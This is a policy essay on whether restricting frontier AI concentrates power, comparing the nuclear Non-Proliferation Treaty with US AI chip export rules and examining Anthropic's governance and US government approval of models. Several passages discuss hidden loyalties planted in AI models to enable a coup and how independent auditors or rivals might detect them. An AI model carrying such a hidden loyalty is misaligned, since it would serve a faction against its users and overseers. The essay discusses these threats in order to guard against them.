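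No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how one could happen. It also doesn't lead directly to open weights. Davidson and colleagues want strong security around models, partly to stop someone from planting a hidden loyalty or taking a copy that lacks safeguards. They also want outsiders to audit models for such loyalties, and developers to share their capabilities with several independent parties. The danger they describe is a strong argument against a restriction that leaves one holder of the best AI, but a much weaker one against a restriction that makes several holders guard their weights.

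Some people who favour restriction accept that it can concentrate power. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside warned in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that governments afraid of terrorists might turn to intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. This, they wrote, could easily become an overcorrection and entrench a totalitarian regime. They still recommended restricting access to the most dangerous systems. Hendrycks's disagreement with his critics is therefore about how much of that risk is worth accepting.

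### Whether the West should have a single project

Some proposals would go much further than licensing and merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the arguments for and against this.

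The strongest reason for a single project is that its developers would have no Western competitor to beat, so they could spend longer on safety. It would probably also be harder to steal from, because attackers would have fewer security systems to target and the project would have government protection and more money than any one company. Pooling the West's chips might put it far enough ahead of China to pause at a critical point.

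Hadshar and Davidson find most of these benefits uncertain. Governments could regulate the race between Western companies without merging them, and competition sometimes makes developers safer, for instance when they examine each other's products. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model. A large single project would be more bureaucratic, and a big enough one would have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

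Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can deal more closely with one project than with six. Its founders could add safeguards, such as a requirement to let many companies sell access to its models, but they think rivals are a better protection, because a policy is easier to abandon than a product a company must sell to survive.

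They think the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but guess that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could protect its weights well enough, or if regulation of several companies would fail. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do.

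Suppose, using invented figures, that having a single frontier AI project would raise the chance of a successful coup from 2% to 5% and cut the chance of other AI catastrophes from 10% to 8%. Centralising would then add three points of one risk and prevent two of the other, so it would be worthwhile only if a coup were less than two-thirds as bad as the other catastrophes. Someone who puts the chance of other catastrophes at 40% and thinks a single project would halve it would readily accept the same added risk of a coup, because the project would prevent 20 points of risk. This suggests that people who disagree about a single project may agree about its effect on power but disagree about how large the other risks are and how much the project would reduce them.

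Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both break even. They think that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well either arrangement is designed. For example, a central body could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies that adapt and sell them.

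### Who controls a permitted firm

If only a few firms may build frontier AI, their internal rules matter even to people who own no shares in them. Anthropic had to publish many of its rules before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which was being offered to the public. One Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. One Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board.

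*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders if most of the founders can't agree. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

The votes held by Anthropic's seven founders far exceed their ownership. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which the founders together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and still 50.1% of the votes. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) puts Elon Musk's claim on SpaceX's profits at about 42% and his share of the votes at more than 80%. Musk has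 more control over his company, but he also loses more money from his mistakes. Anthropic's founders will have less reason to chase profit at others' expense, which reduces the risk from greed but not from bad judgement.

The trust is the main check on them. Lichtenberg names four serving trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, with a fifth seat empty. The trustees have no financial stake through the trust's share, and they can elect directors and remove the ones they elected. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reported that the trust lacked a board majority in early October, before the public offering. It was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break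 a tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, and loops presumes it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One ended in "spectacular failure", one had already been through one crisis, and Anthropic was the third. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

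None of this is unusually sinister, and Anthropic has built in more outside control than most technology companies. Customers who distrust the founders or the trustees can currently buy from OpenAI or Google. If a restriction removed those alternatives, they would have to rely on a trust agreement that outsiders cannot read.

### Approval without a licensing law

The third holder of power is the government that decides who may build or release a model. The US government gained much of this power in 2026 without a licensing law. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified test of whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order asks developers of such models to join a voluntary review and give the government 30 days with a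 model before other "trusted partners" receive it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models count.

The order disclaims any power to require a licence, but Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a licensing system exists anyway. The June controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which Altman publicly called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model, and it became public the next day, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

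Conner thinks that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the sequence of events what OpenAI would have done otherwise. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, and the government had reasons to ask for cooperation after seeing a big jump in hacking ability. Conner also allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

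The framework's secrecy is harder to defend. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in early August and gave the details only to participating companies. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A Semafor columnist compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and suggested that the government has little to hide because it hasn't worked out much yet. Even if he is right, developers have to guess what will get a model approved. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

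Vague criteria give officials room for favouritism. Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor the president's family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The fear isn't confined to one party. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. "Inevitably" goes too far, since many licensing agencies treat applicants fairly, but most of those agencies publish their rules. Reports of personal clashes between Anthropic and the government have already led Leicht and Phillips-Robins to suspect that good relations with officials may matter at least as much as safety.

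Courts may be less able to check informal requests than formal permits. An article in Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory permit without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. A company can also challenge the refusal of a formal permit. When officials merely ask a company to wait, there may be nothing to appeal, and a developer that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned early on that voluntary reviews could become expected.

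Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. American courts already require something similar when a government licenses speech, since the official must decide quickly and go to court to justify a refusal. A formal licence on those terms would concentrate less power than the informal system does, which is a problem for critics who treat licensing as the more extreme measure.

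### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the clearest clash between a frontier developer and a government, Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, worried that the military might come to depend on a model and that the company might then block its use in an emergency. Critics of nonproliferation similarly worry that everyone else will come to depend on a few developers who can restrict how their models are used.

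Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The government normally uses such powers to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of its systems. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one of the sanctions was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

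The California ruling shows that courts can restrain a government that punishes a developer for its views, though this one took about six months. The appeals ruling is more worrying for anyone who hopes private firms will restrain governments. Nonproliferation depends on developers keeping their weights on their own servers, and every developer that does so can influence its models. Read broadly, the majority's reasoning would let the government treat almost any closed developer as a risk once it refuses a request.

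Competition did not strengthen Anthropic's position either. As Conner points out, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, so the Pentagon had another supplier. If Anthropic had been the only permitted developer, its refusal would have carried far more weight, but the government would also have had a much stronger motive to take control of the company, and legal tools for doing so. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on the strength of the courts at the time, and a country can't count on strong courts when it adopts a restriction meant to last for decades.

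### Whether wider access would spread power

Making AI widely available may not spread power widely. Everyone can download an open-weight model, but they can't all run it on the same scale. Someone with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies as someone with 100. And if AI can do AI research, whoever runs the most copies may improve the model fastest and pull further ahead. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned that, even if several projects start out competing, one could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could resist it.

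Their remedies are rules for the leader: outside oversight of how it trains and uses AI, cheap access for others to models close to its best, and an obligation to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, buyers of those weights stay about a year behind. If it grows a hundredfold, they stay about six months behind. The lag therefore shortens as progress speeds up, which is when a lead would be most dangerous.

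These rules fit neither camp's position well. Many supporters of nonproliferation would dislike them because they force a leader to share, but a government has to enforce them, and knowing who has the largest clusters of chips would make that easier. Records of chip sales, which export controls already require, would help. So the compute objection is a good answer to the claim that open weights alone will keep power dispersed, but a poor argument for a restriction that reduces the number of developers, because the owner of the most chips would then have even fewer rivals.

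Firms with rivals abuse their power too. Competition works best against abuses that customers notice and dislike, such as high prices or sudden refusals. It does little when the customer benefits, as when a government buys a tool for spying on its citizens. It also does little about a hidden loyalty unless a competitor finds it and makes it public.

How well competitors can catch hidden abuses depends on their number and their access. Suppose each independent rival has a 30% chance of detecting a loyalty planted in a model. Two rivals would then have a 51% chance of finding it between them, four would have 76% and eight would have 94%. Most of the gain comes from the first few, so a rule that leaves five developers reduces detection far less than one that leaves a single project. But 30% is generous for a rival that can only send the model questions. At 5% each, four rivals would have only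 about a 19% chance. If an auditor who could inspect the training data and code had a 60% chance, that auditor alone would do much better than all four.

A restriction that came with such auditors might therefore expose more than an open market without them. The auditors would have to be independent of both the developer and the government, since either might be hiding something. Hadshar and Davidson's doubt about safeguards inside a single project also applies here, because the auditors' access depends on a policy. A government can end that access with one decision, while getting rid of four competing companies would take longer and attract far more notice.

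## Unequal rules between countries, from the nuclear treaty to AI chip tiers

The firms and officials who gain power when only a few are allowed to build frontier AI are in a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China. Other countries get whatever access those governments allow. A common objection to such unequal rules is that they undermine themselves, because the countries that lose out stop cooperating, find other suppliers or build what they can't buy. The nuclear treaty is a good test of this objection because it has openly given countries different rights for more than half a century.

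### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five countries qualify as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (Russia later took its place), Britain, France and China, which had first tested only in October 1964. No other country can ever qualify, even if it builds nuclear weapons. India, which tested in 1974, could join today only by giving up its weapons.

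Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose official text is available from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving or making them. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power stations, and calls for members who have it to share it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

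In a declassified paper held by the National Security Archive, American officials described Articles I and II as the core of the draft treaty. Countries without the bomb cared at least as much about what they got in return, in Articles IV and VI. But Article II is much stronger than Article VI. It applies from the day a country joins, and international inspectors look for violations. Article VI has no deadline, and no inspector checks whether countries are negotiating. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, who review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

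### India's complaint

India took part in negotiating the treaty in the 1960s but refused to sign it. Its diplomats objected that the treaty stopped new countries from getting nuclear weapons but did nothing definite to stop the five nuclear powers from building more. They argued that a fair treaty would have bound both groups. After India tested again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

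India also had a security reason to keep open the option of building a bomb. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty's cut-off date gave legal recognition to China's weapons and denied it to any that India might build. Because India both objected on principle and feared China, its refusal to join is weak evidence that unfairness alone drives countries away.

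India eventually benefited from staying out of the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, normally bars sales of reactors and fuel to countries that don't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, but it exempted India in 2008. India now has much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that Article IV offers, without having promised under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members that did make that promise could reasonably feel cheated.

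### What the treaty achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In January 2026 there were nine, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). They are the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

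India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built in secret and joined in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The number of nuclear-armed states has therefore grown by only four since the cut-off date.

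The treaty is only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the gap between his figure and today's nine nuclear states doesn't measure the effect of one treaty. Nuclear weapons are expensive, many countries that could have built them had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop weapons programmes. Still, Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, thinks the treaty played a central role in preventing proliferation, and inspections at least gave neighbours a way to check on one another.

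The record on disarmament is worse. The number of warheads worldwide fell by more than 80%, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. But SIPRI attributes the continuing decline entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads, and finds that all nine nuclear-armed countries are relying more on nuclear weapons as instruments of power. In 2017, countries that had tired of waiting for disarmament adopted a separate treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

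The 2026 Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. The immediate dispute was over a paragraph about Iran's failure to comply with the treaty, and Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) puts more weight on American insistence on mentioning Iran, and also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise. The conference's president, Đỗ Hùng Việt, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

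That may be too gloomy. Kimball (2026), the association's director, writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong but follow-through is weak. Members have gone 16 years without a consensus document, but when they met in 2026, North Korea was still the only country to have announced its withdrawal.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule that sorted every country into groups for access to AI chips. BIS wanted to limit the "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters", according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*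 (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions.

Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could get the chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they wouldn't pass them on. The partners included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Officials would refuse licences by default for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule capped imports for about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). These included India, Brazil, Switzerland, Singapore, Poland and Portugal.

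The caps used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models in 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing a cap by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

| Limit for capped countries | TPP | Roughly equal to |
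|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, no licence needed | 26.9 million | 1,700 H100s |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 H100s |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 H100s |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 H100s |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 H100s |

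Officials would normally grant licences up to the country's cap and refuse them beyond it. An approved data-centre operator's chips didn't count towards the cap, so by 2027 one operator could have held more than six times its country's cap. Approved operators had to pass yearly security audits, vet their staff, end their dependence on Chinese chips, report their inventory twice a year and let American officials review their records on site. Those approved for a single country also had to give BIS a list of their customers.

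Companies based in the partner countries could apply for approval to build in most of the world, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in partner countries and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The caps were less severe than they look for training a model, but more severe for keeping up with the frontier. A large cluster of H100s typically achieves perhaps 40% of its top speed, so 50,000 H100s would do about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, the 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5 would take about 38 days. A buyer who used only the small-order exception could match the training run of Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, in a little over three months. A real project needs several times as much computing for experiments, and running a popular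 model for a whole population takes far more. But the caps would not have stopped a determined country from matching the skill of a 2025 model. They served Toner's frontier target by keeping the largest clusters in a few countries, but did little to stop any fixed dangerous capability from spreading.

The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies needed a licence to export them, and officials would presume refusal for recipients based outside the partner countries. This applied even to foreign models trained on controlled American chips, so a Brazilian developer could have needed Washington's permission to export its own model. Published weights were exempt. The threshold for closed models also rose as published models improved, because the rule excluded any closed model that took less computing to train than a model as capable as the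 best published one. A strong release by a Chinese open-weight developer would therefore have loosened the controls on American closed models. Companies in capped countries could still use the most advanced models through an API, without holding a copy.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce them and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry, partners and allies had protested. The Trump administration then took nearly the opposite approach. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an executive order of July 2025, made it policy to get American AI adopted worldwide. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes how, by October, the Commerce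 Department was setting up a programme to promote complete packages of American AI technology to other countries.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Promoting American chips abroad left a gap, because Chinese companies that couldn't legally import the best ones could still rent time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Existing data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems like those online shops use are exempt.

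The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would take about seven months to repeat Kimi K2.5's training run and seven years to repeat GPT-5's. The limit would therefore slow a Chinese developer a lot without stopping it from training useful models. Data centres that share work across a network count as one. A customer could still rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites, but splitting a single training run between them would be difficult.

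The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. The same document formally deletes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

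This rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule, with five newly listed countries instead of about 120 and no caps, but it favours American companies more openly. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for the five countries as long as they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its own data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor next door has to apply for one and wait. Whatever its effect on security, the rule makes the cloud market in those five countries more concentrated.

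The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

### How the two systems compare

Countries joined the NPT by signing and ratifying it, sometimes under pressure from an ally, and a member can leave with three months' notice. The Diffusion Rule was an American regulation that did not require Malaysia's consent, though Malaysia could have negotiated for a larger cap. The 2026 rule is just as one-sided, though foreign governments, like anyone else, can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

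The NPT also offers more in return. Non-nuclear states get a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI, however badly kept, that the five nuclear-weapon states will negotiate away their own weapons. Under the Diffusion Rule, capped countries would have got a ration of chips and continued API access. The United States promised nothing about its own models, and the rule was partly meant to preserve its lead. Neither rule has an equivalent of Article VI, which for AI would be something like a commitment by the leading countries to limit their own most dangerous systems.

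The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board includes governments with and without nuclear weapons, inspects nuclear sites, while under the Diffusion Rule the inspectors would have worked for the exporting government. An operator in Thailand would have handed its customer list to officials from a country whose own cloud companies wanted those customers. The officials may well have kept the list confidential, but an international agency would have been easier to trust.

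Nuclear controls rest on highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a possible bomb, and that figure has barely changed in decades, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI skill falls every year. A country can also rent chips over the internet, which the November 2026 rule had to address, but it can't enrich uranium that way. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because companies in very few places can make the most advanced ones, while uranium deposits exist on every inhabited continent.

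The NPT originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The Diffusion Rule set country caps only to 2027, leaving later figures open, and the US government abandoned the caps after four months. Short terms suit a fast-moving technology, but they make it hard to ask for lasting sacrifices. A data-centre operator that replaced its Chinese chips in early 2025 to qualify for American approval would have paid for a status that disappeared in May.

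### How countries in the middle responded

The European Commission objected to the Diffusion Rule because it gave some EU members freer access to chips than others. Few governments had time to do more than complain before the United States rescinded it. The United Arab Emirates, a capped country, did better by dealing directly with Washington. In the week the caps were dropped, the two countries announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Fifty thousand H100s need roughly 70 megawatts including cooling, so the plan was for about 70 times as much power. Some of the campus's chips would have counted toward American companies' own allowances, but the comparison shows how much more a country can gain from a bilateral deal than from a general rule.

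Governments in Southeast Asia mostly promised cooperation after the November 2026 rule. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country didn't want to be a transit point for chips bound for China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effect on investment.

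These governments had reasons to be careful. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of passing more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, Indonesian officials had already raided its local subsidiary and found unused server racks with the chips missing. Malaysia was checking whether chips imported there had been re-exported. A government in that position risks losing American investment if it resists, and it may also want to stop smuggling for its own reasons. We can therefore infer little from its cooperation about whether it thinks the rule is fair.

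Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes a second dilemma for the region, whether to build on American or Chinese technology. Malaysia faced this choice in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that a national AI system would run on thousands of Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks within days.

Another response is to seek AI sovereignty, the ability to build, run and control the AI a country depends on. Singapore's national AI programme released SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages, in 2023. India approved a programme worth just over $1 billion in March 2024, partly to buy chips for its own developers. In September 2025 Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals, including citizens of close allies, from Anthropic's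 newest models gave supporters of such projects a strong new argument.

However, these projects are poor evidence that American restrictions drive countries to build their own AI. SEA-LION and the Indian programme began before the Diffusion Rule existed, and their makers also wanted better support for local languages and industries. The projects also still depend on foreign technology. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and later versions of SEA-LION adapt open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. A government can use such a model without a foreign company's permission, but buying the chips for the next one still requires a foreign government's approval. None of these models has come close to the frontier so far.

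### Whether unequal rules undermine themselves

The nuclear record supports the objection only in part. India's grievance helped keep it outside the treaty, and it went on to build a bomb. Brazil, which is now on the American chip list, has refused the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, partly because the nuclear powers haven't disarmed. Inequality has therefore made the system harder to strengthen, but it has not made it collapse. Most of the countries that built weapons did so because they feared a particular enemy, and more than 180 others have for decades kept their promise not to have them, even though the treaty gives five countries a permanent privilege.

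States without nuclear weapons have a reason to accept the nuclear powers' privilege that has no close equivalent for AI chips. Suppose two such states are neighbours, and the outcomes have these invented values. If neither arms, each gets 0. If only one arms, it gets 2 and the other gets −4. If both arm, each gets −3. Each does better by arming whatever the other does, since 2 beats 0 and −3 beats −4, yet both prefer 0 to −3. Each will therefore accept a treaty that binds them both, even if five distant powers keep their bombs, because its neighbour's restraint is worth more to it than equality with those powers.

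Suppose each country gains 3 from having its own large data centres, and its neighbour's data centres do it no harm. Each gets 0 if a rule stops both from building and 3 without the rule, so neither would sign. Thailand gains very little from a cap on Malaysia's chips, so a government that wants such a cap has to impose it or pay for it.

A narrower restriction could be more like the nuclear treaty. If a model could help someone design a pathogen that spreads across borders, every country would benefit from keeping that model from its neighbours. A treaty against releasing such models could therefore win real consent, even from countries that will never build one. The same governments would have good reason to reject rationing of general computing power.

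The design of a restriction also affects how quickly countries turn to other suppliers. A country that wants 100,000 H100s but is capped at 50,000 has to get the rest elsewhere or do without. It may well pay a Chinese supplier twice the price, because it has no better offer. A licence requirement without a cap, like the one in the November 2026 rule, leaves that country a legal way to buy all 100,000 from American companies, if officials decide quickly and predictably. Slow or arbitrary decisions would have much the same effect as a cap.

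Neither chip rule has lasted long enough to test this. The Diffusion Rule ended before anyone had to obey it, after American companies protested as much as foreign governments did, so its failure is better evidence about politics in Washington than about defiance abroad. Officials could check whether the newer rule is undermining itself by comparing how many new data centres run on Chinese chips in the five countries it covers and in neighbours it leaves out, such as the Philippines.

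## The reply that wider access multiplies malicious actors

An effective restriction leaves frontier AI with a few firms and governments that other people can identify, monitor and sometimes take to court. Its defenders prefer the dangers of that concentration to letting thousands of strangers each have the means to cause a catastrophe. In a large enough population, someone wants to kill as many people as possible. Most such people have lacked the skill, and a capable model stripped of its safeguards could supply it. If the weapon is a pathogen that spreads by itself, one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

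Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase large-scale risks from malicious actors. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development. They doubt that better defences can keep up, because biological weapons in particular look much easier to make than to defend against. They rate the risk of misuse as high if governments regulate lightly and low if the US government runs a single national project, but they think such a project would carry a high risk of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule. They prefer an international halt to either.

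### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical world in which scientists learned in the 1930s to set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed because scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and batteries. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,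 which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

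The more destructive a kind of attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. This difference is the main reason defenders of AI restrictions talk so much about biology. Some groups have already sought such weapons. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

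Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive with guns, germs or computers. He also worried that designing policy around unlikely extreme cases would lead to bad policy. Hanson's demand for data is reasonable, but data on past harm would show very little about a capability that nobody has had yet.

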